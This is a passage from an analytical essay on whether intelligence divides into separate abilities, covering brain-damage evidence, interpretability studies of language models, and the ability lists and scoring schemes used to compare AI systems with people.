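Carruthers also meant much less by "module" than Fodor did, allowing modules to draw on some outside information and share parts. Barrett and Kurzban (2006), in *Modularity in cognition*, go further and define modules by functional specialisation rather than by Fodor's criteria. These looser definitions make massive modularity easier to believe, but they remove much of the conflict with Fodor, who never denied that parts of the mind might specialise. Modules that share parts are also compatible with the positive correlations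 between test scores, since differences in a shared part would affect several abilities together.

Fodor's main reply, in a 2000 book, is known as the input problem. If every part of the mind deals with one kind of material, something has to send each piece of incoming information to the right part. That dispatcher would have to deal with every kind of material, so it couldn't be a specialised module itself. The anthropologist Clark Barrett answered that no dispatcher is necessary. Perceptual systems could put their results into a common pool, and each specialised system could take up only what fits it, as an enzyme binds only to molecules of the right shape. Barrett's answer succeeds against the argument as Fodor stated it, but it makes all the specialised systems depend on a common pool, which a list of separate abilities would leave out.

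None of these general arguments settles the matter, and there is little direct evidence for modules of high-level thought. Some researchers proposed a special mechanism for reasoning about social exchanges, such as working out who has given something in return for a benefit and who hasn't. But patients who are bad at this kind of reasoning also have other social difficulties.

### What brain damage can show

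The case for modules is much stronger in perception, where much of the evidence comes from patients who have lost one capacity and kept the rest. People with akinetopsia can't see motion but otherwise have normal minds. People with achromatopsia see no colour. Psychologists call it a double dissociation when one patient can see colour but not motion and another can see motion but not colour.

Both patients are necessary for the argument. If doctors had only met people who could see colour but not motion, motion might simply be harder to see and the first ability to fail in any damaged visual system. A patient with the opposite pattern rules out that explanation, because motion can't be both harder and easier to see than colour. The amnesic patient H.M., who could no longer form lasting memories of events but kept his intelligence, is a famous example of one-way evidence.

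A double dissociation therefore shows that each capacity needs something the other can do without, but not how much the two have in common. In the version of Thomson's model described earlier, arithmetic draws on 4,900 small mental elements and vocabulary on 6,400, and they share 3,136. An injury confined to the 1,764 elements that only arithmetic uses would ruin arithmetic and spare vocabulary. An injury confined to the 3,264 that only vocabulary uses would do the reverse. Two patients with these injuries would show a perfect double dissociation, even though nearly two-thirds of the elements arithmetic uses also serve vocabulary.

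Published cases may also make the mind look more divided than it is, because most brain injuries impair several abilities at once, while researchers write about the rare patients who lose only one. Losing only one ability does not prove that the damaged region had only one function. The fusiform face area, which neuroscientists once thought was dedicated to faces, also becomes active when people look at cars and birds.

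### Parts that are nearly separate

Fodor's definition makes separateness sound all-or-nothing. Herbert Simon, an American economist and AI pioneer, had offered a more flexible idea in his 1962 paper *The Architecture of Complexity*. He called a system nearly decomposable if the interactions within its parts are much stronger than those between them.

Simon's example was a building. The outer walls let no heat through, the walls between rooms let a little through, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. Take two rooms with two cubicles each. Cubicles 1 and 2 are in the left room, and cubicle 3 is across the wall from cubicle 1. The temperature of cubicle 1 then changes as follows:

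$$\frac{dT_1}{dt} = k(T_2 - T_1) + \varepsilon(T_3 - T_1)$$

Here $k$ is how easily heat passes through the partition and $\varepsilon$ is how easily it passes through the wall. The other cubicles follow the same rule. If $k$ is 1 per minute and $\varepsilon$ is 0.01, a temperature difference between two cubicles in the same room halves in about 21 seconds, while a difference between the two rooms' average temperatures takes about 35 minutes to halve.

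Someone who studies the left room for a minute can therefore ignore the right room with almost no error. If she studies it for an afternoon, she has to account for the right room, but she needs only its average temperature, not the temperature of each cubicle.

This condition is weaker than Fodor's, and it may be all that a tester needs. Reasoning and memory can influence each other constantly and still be studied one at a time, provided that the influence is weak over the length of the test. Poor memory may hardly affect someone's score on a two-minute puzzle, but in a month-long project, each forgotten decision causes further mistakes. Separate short tests could therefore measure a system's short-term performance accurately but mislead testers about its long-term performance.

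Simon's long-time collaborator Allen Newell complained in 1973 that studying the mind piece by piece was not producing a theory of the whole, even though the individual experiments were good. In *You Can't Play 20 Questions with Nature and Win*, he observed that psychologists kept finding new phenomena and asking either-or questions about them, such as whether people search their memory one item at a time or all at once. He suggested that researchers instead build a single program that performs many tasks, or completely analyse one complex task, such as chess.

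A cognitive profile has the gap that Newell described. Its ten scores don't explain how a system decides which ability to use, or how it passes the result of one to another. But his objection is much weaker when a profile is used to record what a system can do than when it is used to explain how the system works.

### Specialised parts inside language models

The question of separate mechanisms is easier to investigate in language models than in people, because researchers can switch off any part of a model to see what happens and then switch it on again. They can't damage a healthy person's brain for the same purpose.

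Much of this research starts from a distinction that Kyle Mahowald, Anna Ivanova and colleagues drew in 2024. Formal linguistic competence is the ability to get the form of language right, including grammar and word choice. Functional linguistic competence is the ability to use language to achieve something, which also requires reasoning, knowledge of the world and an understanding of other people. In the human brain, the regions that respond to language seem to be distinct from those that support these other abilities. The models of the time wrote fluently but reasoned badly and invented facts. Mahowald and colleagues suggested that they might do better with separate machinery for each kind of competence. Models have since become much better at reasoning, but it is still unclear whether separate machinery would help.

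In *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) looked for a division between language and thought in five models. For each of ten tasks, half formal and half functional, they found the model's circuit, the smallest part of the network that can still do the task when the rest is disrupted. The formal circuits overlapped little with the functional ones, as expected if the two were separate. But they also overlapped little with one another, so there was no single language part. A division did appear when the researchers tested each circuit on other tasks, because formal circuits did better on other formal tasks than on functional ones. Whether a model appears to have separate parts for language and thought can therefore depend on how researchers compare the parts.

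A larger study, *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026), found a much clearer division. The researchers gave six models 46 tasks in four domains, each of which has its own network in the human brain: language, formal reasoning (which includes arithmetic, logic and computer code), reasoning about the physical world, and social reasoning. They wrote the questions in pairs that differ in one detail and have different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. By comparing a model's activity on the two questions, they estimated how much each artificial neuron contributed to the answer, then selected the 0.1% of neurons that contributed most to each task.

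The overlap between these sets of neurons averaged 12.9% for tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for tasks in different domains. Han and colleagues then took the top neurons for one task, replaced their activity with activity from the other question in the pair, and measured the effect on the remaining tasks. On average, accuracy fell by 25.9% on tasks in the same domain and by 2.5% on tasks in other domains. The effect was uneven:

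| Domain of the disrupted neurons | Loss of accuracy on other tasks in that domain | Loss of accuracy on tasks in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4% | less than 0.5% |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% |

These results include a double dissociation. Models with disrupted language neurons made grammatical mistakes but mostly reasoned as before, while models with disrupted physical-reasoning neurons reached wrong conclusions in grammatical sentences. Physical problems mention objects and social ones mention feelings, so Han and colleagues tested whether the neurons merely track subject matter. They used GPT-2, an old and weak model that can represent such words but couldn't do the reasoning tasks. It showed a division between language and everything else, but none between the three kinds of reasoning.

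This is good evidence only of specialisation. Two random selections of 0.1% of the neurons would share about 0.1% of their members, so even a 3.0% overlap between domains is far above chance. Even within a domain, most of the important neurons differ from task to task. The small loss for social reasoning suggests that this domain is less unified than arithmetic and logic. Its boundaries may also be uncertain. *On Emergent Social World Models* (2026) reports that, in experiments on 20 models, understanding other people's beliefs shared important units with pragmatic reasoning (working out what a speaker means beyond the literal words). One list of abilities might put pragmatic reasoning under language and another under social skill.

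The neurons for different domains sit in the same layers of the network, and every layer reads from and writes to the same running record of the model's activity. These experiments don't show that any domain is closed to information from the others. The parts Han and colleagues found are modules in Barrett and Kurzban's sense, but there is no evidence that they are modules in Fodor's.

### A shared workspace

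Other experiments looked for a workspace that a model's specialised parts share. The idea comes from global workspace theory, a theory of consciousness in which the brain has many specialised processors that mostly work on their own but can all use information that enters a shared workspace. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) searched for such a workspace in models made by their employer, Anthropic, mainly Claude Sonnet 4.5.

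They began with concepts that the model is in a position to put into words. At each layer $\ell$ of the network, a long list of numbers $h_\ell$ represents the state of the model's processing. They calculated how a small change in this state affects the final state, from which the model produces its words, and averaged the result over a thousand texts:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final}}}{\partial h_\ell}\right]$$

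This gives, for each word in the model's vocabulary, the pattern of activity that on average makes the model more likely to produce that word now or later. Usually about 25 of these patterns are active at a time. Gurnee and colleagues call the patterns the J-space. The patterns account for at most a tenth of the variation in the model's activity.

The J-space holds intermediate steps in reasoning as well as words the model is preparing to output. When the model completes a sentence about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, the pattern for "spider" appears, though neither the question nor the answer contains the word. When the researchers replaced it with the pattern for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Swaps like this gave the expected new answer in 70% of 50 two-step questions. The model can also use a single pattern for several purposes. When the researchers replaced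 the pattern for "France" with the one for "China", the model gave China's capital, language and continent in answer to different questions. Over a wider range of topics, though, the expected answer ranked first in only 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when the researchers doubled the strength of the swap.

Gurnee and colleagues then suppressed the strongest J-space patterns and tested the model on fourteen kinds of task. It classified the sentiment of texts, found answers in passages and answered multiple-choice questions about academic subjects about as well as before. It became much worse at two-step reasoning, translation, analogies and writing sonnets, and fell well below a smaller model from the same company.

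These groups of tasks don't match the usual lists of abilities. Multiple-choice and trivia questions both test knowledge, but under suppression the model kept its score on multiple-choice questions and lost much of its score on trivia, where it had to produce the answer itself. Suppression also did far less harm to its results on mathematical word problems when it wrote out its steps than when it had to answer at once. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that writing the steps down replaces holding them in the J-space.

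Finding a shared workspace doesn't decide between Fodor's view and massive modularity. It could support Fodor's picture of automatic specialists below and general thought above, but it also closely resembles the common pool that Barrett proposed in defence of massive modularity. Gurnee and colleagues say they have no evidence that the processing outside the J-space consists of encapsulated modules. Their method finds only concepts that can be named with a single item of the model's vocabulary, and they can't predict which tasks will need the J-space.

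Dehaene and Naccache (2026) point out in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* that Claude's J-space consists of patterns across ordinary units, rather than a separate part of the network. These units carry other information at the same time. For the brain, by contrast, their version of global workspace theory predicts special neurons with long connections. One network can therefore contain both specialised neurons and a shared workspace, so the findings of Han and colleagues don't contradict those of Gurnee and colleagues.

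### Useful tests without matching parts

An ability can be worth testing even if no part of the mind or machine corresponds to it. A driving examiner marks parking separately from motorway driving because some learners can do one and not the other, even though they use the same eyes, hands and brain for both. Similarly, a company that needs a model for translation wants to know how well it translates, whether or not the model has a separate mechanism for translation.

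Conversely, a model can have a mechanism for something nobody would count as part of general intelligence. For example, Claude tracks how many characters it has written on a line so that it can start a new line in the right place, and it does this without the J-space.

Knowing a system's mechanisms is most useful when conditions change. A test score predicts later performance as long as the system keeps doing the task the same way, but an evaluator can't tell from scores alone when it will stop. If an evaluator tests a model on math problems with room to write out its steps, and a user then asks for immediate answers, the model has to solve the problems differently, and the evaluator's score may no longer apply.

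## The ability lists now used to compare AI with people

Since 2025, three groups have published lists of human abilities for comparing AI with people. Hendrycks and colleagues adapted theirs from the CHC theory of intelligence. Burnell and colleagues drew more widely on psychology and neuroscience. The OECD, which advises governments on economic and education policy, started from the abilities people use in their jobs. The lists overlap, but the same AI system could look quite different on each.

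### Ten abilities worth ten points each

Hendrycks and colleagues, one of whom is the CHC researcher Kevin McGrew, list ten abilities and give each of them 10 points out of 100. They scored two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025:

| Ability | What it covers | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, social science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Everything from single letters to long documents | 6 | 10 |
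| Mathematics | Arithmetic, algebra, geometry, probability, calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Solving unfamiliar problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Holding and changing information for a short time | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Taking in new information and keeping it | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling knowledge quickly, without making things up | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Understanding and producing images and video | 0 | 4 |
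| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm and music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Doing simple tasks quickly | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

The first version of the paper gave GPT-5 a score of 58%, a figure also reported in the AI Safety Newsletter's *New AGI Definition and Senate Bill Would Establish Liability for AI Harms*. In August 2026, the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still gave scores only for these two models, so the table dates from 2025 and may not describe newer models.

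AI Frontiers' *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, an article about the scores, describes GPT-5 as roughly halfway to AGI. This is right as a count of points, but the count is little guide to how long the second half will take. GPT-5 scored 57, up 30 points from GPT-4's 27. Ten of those points came from sight and hearing, where GPT-4 had scored nothing. Memory storage, memory retrieval and speed gained no points, and they account for 23 of the 43 points that GPT-5 still lacked. Extending a straight line through the two scores would give a poor forecast, because reaching 100 would require gains in abilities that had not improved.

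### From an ability to its test questions

The ten abilities are not a fixed exam. Hendrycks and colleagues describe tasks and give examples, and they invite anyone to try the tasks on a model and grade the answers with the best tests available at the time. For many tasks they also name an existing test and a pass mark. On-the-spot reasoning, for example, has five parts:

| Part | Test | Standard for full marks | Points available | GPT-5 |
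|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deduction | Logic puzzles | 86% correct (human level) | 2 | 2 |
| Induction | Raven's matrices, shown as pictures and described in words | Better than 90% of people on both forms | 4 | 2 |
| Theory of mind | Questions about what other people know, want or believe | Human level on two tests (87.5% and 85.4%) | 2 | 2 |
| Planning | Travel plans and block stacking | 90% on each | 1 | 1 |
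| Adaptation | Wisconsin Card Sorting Test | Fewer than 15 errors | 1 | 0 |

In a sample question on theory of mind, Mary picks up a can of Pringles in a supermarket and walks to the cashier. The crisps inside are mouldy, and the question asks whether she knows this. A planning question asks for a plan for a 14-day trip to London, Bucharest and Reykjavik, with direct flights between only some of the cities and a friend to meet in Bucharest near the end.

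In the card sorting test, the examinee sorts cards by colour, shape or number without knowing which is correct. The examiner says only "right" or "wrong", and changes the rule without warning once the examinee has learned it. The examinee then has to drop the old rule and find the new one. GPT-5 got no points for this.

Raven's matrices are grids of shapes with one missing, which the examinee has to work out from the pattern. Hendrycks and colleagues wrote two private sets of them. The test has two forms, pictures and words, and on each a model earns one point if it does better than half of people and two points if it does better than 90%. GPT-5's two points out of four could therefore mean that it earned one point on each form, or that it beat 90% of people on one form and did not beat half on the other.

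Marking is just as coarse elsewhere. Visual perception includes five skills, such as captioning pictures and noticing when a video shows something impossible. A model with one of these skills gets 2 points and a model with all five gets 4, with no score in between. For visual reasoning, a model must pass every test to get any points, and one of the tests is reading clocks. A model that failed only the clock test would score zero, so GPT-5's zero doesn't mean that it couldn't reason about pictures. A model gets four points for memory retrieval only if it makes up answers to less than 5% of a set of factual questions. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both got zero for this, though GPT-5 may have made up far fewer answers.

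GPT-5's zero for long-term memory storage is more informative, because it scored zero on all nine parts of that ability. In these tests, the examiner tells the model something, gives it the equivalent of two days or a week of other experiences, and then asks about the original information in a new session with internet search and other outside tools switched off. The model might have to retell the plot of a 3,000-word story, repeat a phone number, or tidy a table of data using a method it learned the week before.

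Some of the point values are also odd. One of the ten speed tests, which involves moving a virtual mouse to do things like draw circles or close browser tabs, is worth one point, as much as planning. In people, reasoning tests are good predictors of results on other tests, but this may not be true of AI systems, so Hendrycks and colleagues prefer not to assume that reasoning matters more and weight the ten abilities equally. They accept that other weights could be reasonable.

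### Who is the well-educated adult?

The comparison is meant to be with a well-educated adult, but the pass marks are set at different levels of ability. To earn a point on a speed test, a model has to be at least as fast as the average well-educated adult. To get full marks in induction, it has to beat 90% of people. In science, it can earn full marks with the top grade in two subjects on the Advanced Placement exams, which American high-school students can take for university credit. About a fifth of students who take one of these exams typically get the top grade.

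Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that a score of 100% represents a "highly proficient" person who has mastered every area, rather than someone with a college degree. Probably nobody would score 100%. About half of well-educated adults are slower than average on each speed test, so one chosen at random can expect around 5 of the 10 points for speed. One visual task is to generate a short video of a grizzly bear catching a fish, which no person can do without equipment. The paper uses such tasks to roughly measure imagination.

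This means the score doesn't quite match the definition of AGI it is supposed to indicate. If a well-educated adult would score 80, for example, an AI system could match that adult long before it reached 100. The paper doesn't give a human total, so it is hard to know what to compare GPT-5's 57 with. Even if the human total were below 100, though, GPT-5 would still trail people on its worst result, since almost any adult would earn points for remembering a story two days later.

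Another difficulty is that the abilities depend on one another, so a single weakness can lower several scores. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that advanced mathematics also requires reasoning, and that following a film requires sight, hearing and working memory. GPT-4 got full marks for working memory with text, but lost the other 8 working memory points because those tests use sounds, pictures or both. It also lost all 20 points for visual and auditory processing. A reader who saw only its working memory score of 2 out of 10 might conclude that it kept losing track of things, when the main problem was that it couldn't see or hear.

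Hendrycks and colleagues also caution that their examples are in English, that some of the cultural questions centre on the United States, and that the knowledge tests cover only a selection of subjects. They recommend publishing the whole profile as well as the total, because the total alone can hide a serious weakness.

### DeepMind's ten faculties

*Levels of AGI*, an earlier Google DeepMind paper by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues (2023), treated intelligence as multidimensional and a matter of degree. It set out stages based on how capable and how general a system is. The OECD notes that the paper described a superhuman AGI as one that "outperforms 100% of humans", and considers definitions of this kind too abstract to measure in practice.

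Burnell and colleagues propose a way to do the measuring. They believe that earlier attempts, including the one by Hendrycks and colleagues, don't cover all of human cognition and lack solid comparisons with people. To compile their own list, they used experiments, brain imaging, studies of patients and computer models of the mind. This breadth is an advantage, since factor analysis can't detect an ability that everyone has to the same degree. They list eight basic faculties:

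- perception
- generation, which means producing speech, text or actions
- attention
- learning
- memory
- reasoning
- metacognition, which means knowing about one's own thinking and monitoring it
- executive functions, such as planning, resisting habits and switching between tasks

The other two faculties, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these. A person solving a practical problem, for instance, has to understand it, recall relevant facts, break it into steps and carry them out.

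The detailed version of the list includes some unexpected abilities, such as taking in text directly, which people can't do because they have to see, hear or touch words. Burnell and colleagues suggest that an AGI should understand a text at least as well as a person who reads it. They also count forgetting as an ability, because a memory full of outdated information is hard to use. They list deception and persuasion under social skills but warn that these could be harmful, so a high score is not always desirable.

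The evaluation has three steps. First, the evaluator gives the system a wide range of tasks for each faculty. The tasks should be private, so that developers can't have trained the system on them, and an independent organisation should check both the tasks and the results. Some tasks should be easy for people, since AI systems sometimes fail at things that people find simple. Next, a large, representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school does the same tasks, with the same instructions and tools. Finally, the evaluator works out what percentage of these people the system outperformed on each faculty, and how uncertain each figure is. A model can give very different answers when it does the same task twice, which adds to the uncertainty.

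This human standard is based on real people, unlike the well-educated adult standard, but it still needs careful interpretation. If nearly everyone scores 20 out of 20 on an easy task, a system that scores 19 will outperform almost nobody.

It is also much harder to be above the human median on all ten faculties than to be a typical human. Half of people are above the median on any one faculty. If the ten faculties were unrelated, the share of people above the median on all of them would be

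$$\left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{10} = \frac{1}{1024}$$

Human abilities are correlated, so the share of people who reach the median on all ten faculties is larger than it would be if the abilities were independent. It would be 1 in 11 if the scores followed a bell curve and each pair of faculties correlated at 0.5. A system could therefore fall short of this standard and still have a profile much like that of most people. Burnell and colleagues nevertheless regard a score below the median on even one faculty as a significant weakness, likely to cause trouble in some real situations. They also say that a system that lags behind humans on any of the ten clearly can't match the generality of human intelligence. If lagging behind means scoring below the median, most people can't match it either.

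Burnell and colleagues haven't yet published a profile of a real AI system, partly because there aren't enough suitable tests. They found large gaps in the tests for attention, learning, metacognition and social cognition, and many of the good tests in other areas are public, so the answers may be in models' training data. The three profiles in their paper describe imaginary systems: one with significant weaknesses, one above the human median on everything, and one that outperforms everyone in the sample.

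To help fill the gaps, Burnell and colleagues announced a competition on Kaggle, a website that hosts data-science contests. Between March 17 and April 16, 2026, entrants could submit tests of executive functions or of the four faculties just mentioned, for prizes totaling $200,000. Google planned to announce the winners on June 1. According to *Kaggle AGI Progress 2026* (2026), an entrant's account, the competition was held because current benchmarks mix recall with reasoning, which makes it hard to tell whether a model has solved a new problem or matched it to something in its training data. Even excellent entries would cover only half of the ten faculties, and would produce percentiles only after a representative sample of people had taken the same tests.

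### The OECD's nine scales

The OECD published a trial version of its AI Capability Indicators in 2025. Economists who study automation often analyze work task by task, but there are thousands of tasks, and most require several abilities. The OECD hoped a short list of abilities would be easier for policy makers to follow.

The OECD developed nine scales with a group of 30 computer scientists, psychologists and testing experts. Five cover language, vision, creativity, problem solving and social interaction. Another combines metacognition with critical thinking, and one combines memory, learning and knowledge. The last two, manipulation (handling objects) and robotic intelligence, concern physical work. Bortolaso (2025), in *OECD AI Capability Indicators Technical Report*, counts ten indicators in the longer technical report, the tenth being consciousness.

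Each scale has five levels. Level 1 covers problems that AI has already solved, such as finding information with Google Search. At level 5, AI can do everything that the human ability involves. The levels in between are meant to differ in kind, not just by a few points on a test. Experts rate AI at the highest level where it performs reliably. They use test results if there are any, but for social interaction and creativity they rely largely on their own judgement.

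The scales also vary in whether they compare AI with average people or with experts, an inconsistency the OECD says it wants to resolve. The first ratings date from November 2024, before GPT-5 existed, and the OECD planned to update them in early 2026.

These ratings describe the whole field of AI, not a single system. Experts consider language models, robots and specialised programs together, and the OECD warns that any one system may lack some of the abilities in its ratings. Still, it suggests that level 5 on every scale could serve as a benchmark for human-level general intelligence. This would be a mistake under the current rating method, because if one machine reached level 5 in language and another reached it in manipulation, AI would receive both ratings, though neither machine could do what the other does. Shevlin and colleagues worried about a machine that passes each test with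 a separate device. Under the OECD's method, those devices could even be in different machines. The OECD could fix this by requiring one system to reach level 5 on all nine scales.

The method makes more sense for studying jobs, because an employer can buy a robot and a language model separately. According to Digital Watch's *New OECD measure compares AI and job capabilities*, a later OECD paper compares the ratings with what different occupations require and calculates how far AI falls short.

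### What the lists disagree about

The three lists treat many abilities differently:

| | Hendrycks and colleagues | Burnell and colleagues | OECD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | One of the ten abilities | Measured for every faculty, but not a faculty itself | No scale |
| Learning | Mostly under long-term memory storage | A separate faculty | Shares a scale with knowledge and memory |
| Attention | Part of reasoning and working memory | A separate faculty | No scale |
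| Social cognition | Spread over knowledge, vision and reasoning | A composite faculty | A scale for social interaction |
| Metacognition | Not listed | A separate faculty | Shares a scale with critical thinking |
| Creativity | Partly covered by tests of fluency | Spread over several faculties | A separate scale |
| Mathematics | One of the ten abilities | Part of reasoning and problem solving | No separate scale |
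| Bodily movement | Left out, except for a virtual mouse | Part of generation | Two scales |

Some of these differences are only in how the same task is classified. The question about Mary and the mouldy crisps is classed as reasoning on one list and social cognition on another, but this doesn't affect whether a system answers it correctly.

How a list divides abilities affects the total score. If every ability has equal weight, splitting one into three triples its weight. GPT-5 has 29 of the 30 points for general knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics. All three consist largely of things people learn from their culture, so another researcher might reasonably combine them into one ability, much like crystallized intelligence in Cattell and Horn's theory. For the same answers, GPT-5 would then have 9.7 of 10 points for the combined ability and 28 for the other seven, or 47% of the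 80 points available. If the researcher instead kept the original list and removed only speed, as Burnell and colleagues do, GPT-5 would have 54 of 90 points, or 60%.

How a list groups abilities can also hide a weakness. GPT-5's zero for memory is visible because Hendrycks and colleagues separate storing new information from recalling old information and from general knowledge. On the DeepMind list, knowledge of facts is part of memory, so a model that knew many facts but forgot every conversation might get a middling memory score. The evaluator would have to look at the separate tasks, or at the score for learning, to find the problem.

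The lists also differ on what counts as part of intelligence. Speed is on the CHC list because some people consistently work through simple tasks faster than others. Burnell and colleagues leave it off mainly because an AI system's speed also depends on its hardware and network connection. Moving a model to better chips can make it faster overnight, and nothing comparable happens to people. An ability that is useful for comparing people with each other can therefore be much less useful for comparing them with machines.

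Whether a list includes movement depends mostly on its purpose. Hendrycks and colleagues leave it out because they want to measure the mind rather than the quality of its sensors and motors. The OECD includes it because it wants to know which jobs AI can do, and a list without movement would be little help in assessing jobs like plumbing or nursing.

The first premise of the argument is that human general intelligence divides into abilities that researchers can list. The existence of three different lists is no evidence against this premise if it requires only a useful division, but it matters more if the premise requires one correct division. A country, for example, can be divided into counties or river basins. Both divisions cover all the land, but counties are more useful for collecting taxes and river basins for predicting floods.

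The differences between the lists make it harder to believe that researchers have found a single correct way to divide intelligence into abilities. All the lists cover memory, vision, language and problem solving in some form. This agreement would be more impressive if the groups had worked from separate evidence, but they all relied on human psychology, and Burnell and colleagues knew the earlier list.

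How a list divides up abilities doesn't affect the conclusion that a system with full marks has general intelligence, as long as the lists being compared cover the same ground and test it equally well. A partial score, such as the one that puts GPT-5 57% of the way to AGI, requires a good reason to divide and weight the abilities in one particular way, and none of the three groups claims to have one. Hendrycks and colleagues call their weights one of many possible configurations. The OECD calls its scales a beta version and plans to add more. Burnell and colleagues describe their list as a starting point and expect AI systems to develop abilities that don't fit neatly into any of their ten faculties.

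## Whether a human test measures the same ability in a machine

Psychologists design their tests for people and check them on people, so a machine's score may not mean what the same score means for a person. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that researchers should stop evaluating AI with human tests and develop tests for AI instead. They compare the practice to putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm, where a reading of zero would not mean that the robot was dead.

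### Validity and invariance

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability its makers claim it measures. Sühr and colleagues adopt a strict definition from the psychologist Denny Borsboom and his collaborators, under which a test is valid if the ability exists and differences in it cause differences in scores. Bathroom scales are valid for weight because heavier people press harder on the spring. Both conditions are hard to establish for mental abilities. In the 1970s, psychologists proposed that people have a working memory as well as simple short-term storage, and it took decades of experiments to show that the two are distinct.

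A test can also be valid for one group and not for another. A school might give arithmetic word problems to native English speakers and to recent arrivals still learning English. Among pupils equally good at arithmetic, 80% of the native speakers might solve a certain problem but only 50% of the recent arrivals, because some of them don't know the word "dozen". The same score would then indicate different levels of arithmetic ability in the two groups.

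Measurement invariance is the condition that rules this out. If $X$ is the score, $\theta$ the ability and $g$ the group, a test is invariant when

$$P(X = x \mid \theta, g) = P(X = x \mid \theta)$$

On an invariant test, once you know someone's ability, knowing their group doesn't help you predict their score any better. The groups' average scores may still differ. If the recent arrivals had missed two years of school, for example, the test would show that they were behind in arithmetic.

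A simple model shows what can go wrong:

$$X = \alpha_g + \lambda_g\theta + \varepsilon$$

Here $\lambda_g$ is the test's loading on the ability in that group. The intercept $\alpha_g$ is the expected score of someone of average ability, which we set to zero, and $\varepsilon$ is everything else that affects the score. If the loading is 3 in both groups, and the intercept is 10 for native speakers and 7 for recent arrivals, then a native speaker who scores 10 is probably about average at arithmetic, while a recent arrival with the same score is probably one unit above average. An examiner who knew this could correct for it by adding three points to the recent arrivals' scores. No fixed correction works if the loadings differ, and if the loading in one group is zero, that group's scores carry no information about the ability.

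### Repeating digits

In a digit span test, an examiner presents digits one at a time and the examinee repeats them in order. The lists get longer until the examinee fails. *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models* (2026) gives the usual human span as seven, plus or minus two. The average falls to five when the examinee has to repeat the list backwards. The test measures working memory in people because they have to hold the digits in mind after the digits are gone.

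*Strong Memory, Weak Control* (2025) reports that language models repeated lists of up to 50 digits, the longest tried, almost perfectly. The digits stay in the model's context window, the input that contains the whole conversation. *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models* (2025) argues that the model can look back at them, so the test examines the context window instead of working memory. The result therefore doesn't show that models have seven times as much working memory as a person, just as reading 50 digits from a card wouldn't show that a person has an extraordinary memory. In terms of the model above, digit span's loading on working memory may be close to zero for machines.

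Most of the models could repeat only 11 to 20 digits in reverse, less than half their forward span, whereas people's span falls by about 30%. The digits were still in the input, so the models can't have lost them. They may have lost track of position in the list, which would be a different weakness from the one that limits people.

This affects the working memory scores that Hendrycks and colleagues gave. One sample question gives the model the list 10, 20, 30 and asks it to add 40 and then reverse the list. GPT-4's full marks for working memory with text show that it could follow instructions about a list in its input, but people with poor working memory can do the same with a pencil and paper.

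A better test would keep the needed information out of the input. For example, an examiner could tell a model to choose a number without writing it down, ask whether the number is even, whether it is above 50 and so on, and then check whether any number fits all the answers. Such a test might measure something like the shared workspace that researchers found in Claude, which holds intermediate steps that the model doesn't write down. This workspace resembles human working memory more than the context window does, though nobody has shown that it limits Claude the way working memory limits people.

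### IQ tests

IQ tests combine many kinds of question into one score. After IBM's Watson program won the television quiz *Jeopardy!*, Douglas Detterman, editor of the journal *Intelligence*, challenged AI researchers to try their programs on IQ tests instead of single feats like this. In *IQ tests are not for machines, yet*, Dowe and Hernández-Orallo (2012) agreed that the thinking behind IQ tests was a much better guide to machine intelligence than chess or quiz shows, but they did not accept the tests themselves.

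In *On the universality of cognitive tests*, Dowe and Hernández-Orallo (2013) say the main objection to using human tests on machines is that programs without any intelligence can score well. In 2003, Dowe and Sanghi wrote a small program that did relatively well on many IQ tests. Given the series 3, 7, 11, 15, for example, a program can subtract each number from the next, find that the difference is always 4, and answer 19. A few more rules of this kind will cover many of the series that test writers use. *On the Measure of Intelligence* points out that in such cases the developers have solved the problems themselves, in general form, and written down the solution, so the score reflects the developers' intelligence.

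A psychologist cares about number series because people who are good at them tend to be good at other things. She can reasonably guess from a high score that someone has a large vocabulary and will learn a new job quickly. That guess relies on correlations that researchers have found in people. The little program's score doesn't predict any other abilities, since the program has no vocabulary and can't learn a job.

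Language models can do much more than this program, so a high IQ score is more informative about them. But the correlations between people's scores on different tests still don't automatically hold for models. Researchers need data on models to establish whether models' scores also rise and fall together, and if they do, the reason may not be the same as in people.

Even among models, equal scores can reflect different abilities. MMLU, a widely used benchmark of exam questions, has 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry. Sühr and colleagues point out that extra training on law could raise a model's average, and that it would be absurd to conclude the model had become more generally intelligent. People can also study for a test, but a person's IQ score usually comes from questions they haven't practised at length. Different models have had training in different parts of the test, and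 outsiders rarely know how much.

### Questions the model has seen before

Contamination means a model's training data contains the test questions or close copies of them. The model may then repeat an answer it has learned instead of working it out. In the equation above, contamination raises the intercept for those questions without increasing the model's ability.

Evaluators can estimate the damage by writing new questions of the same kind. Say a model gets 85 of 100 published questions right, but only 65 of 100 new ones. If it simply knew the answers to some share $c$ of the published questions and solved the rest at its usual rate, then

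$$c + 0.65(1 - c) = 0.85$$

which gives $c \approx 0.57$. A gap of 20 points could therefore mean that the model had memorised more than half of the test. The calculation assumes that the new questions are just as hard. The evaluator can check this by giving both sets to people who have seen neither.

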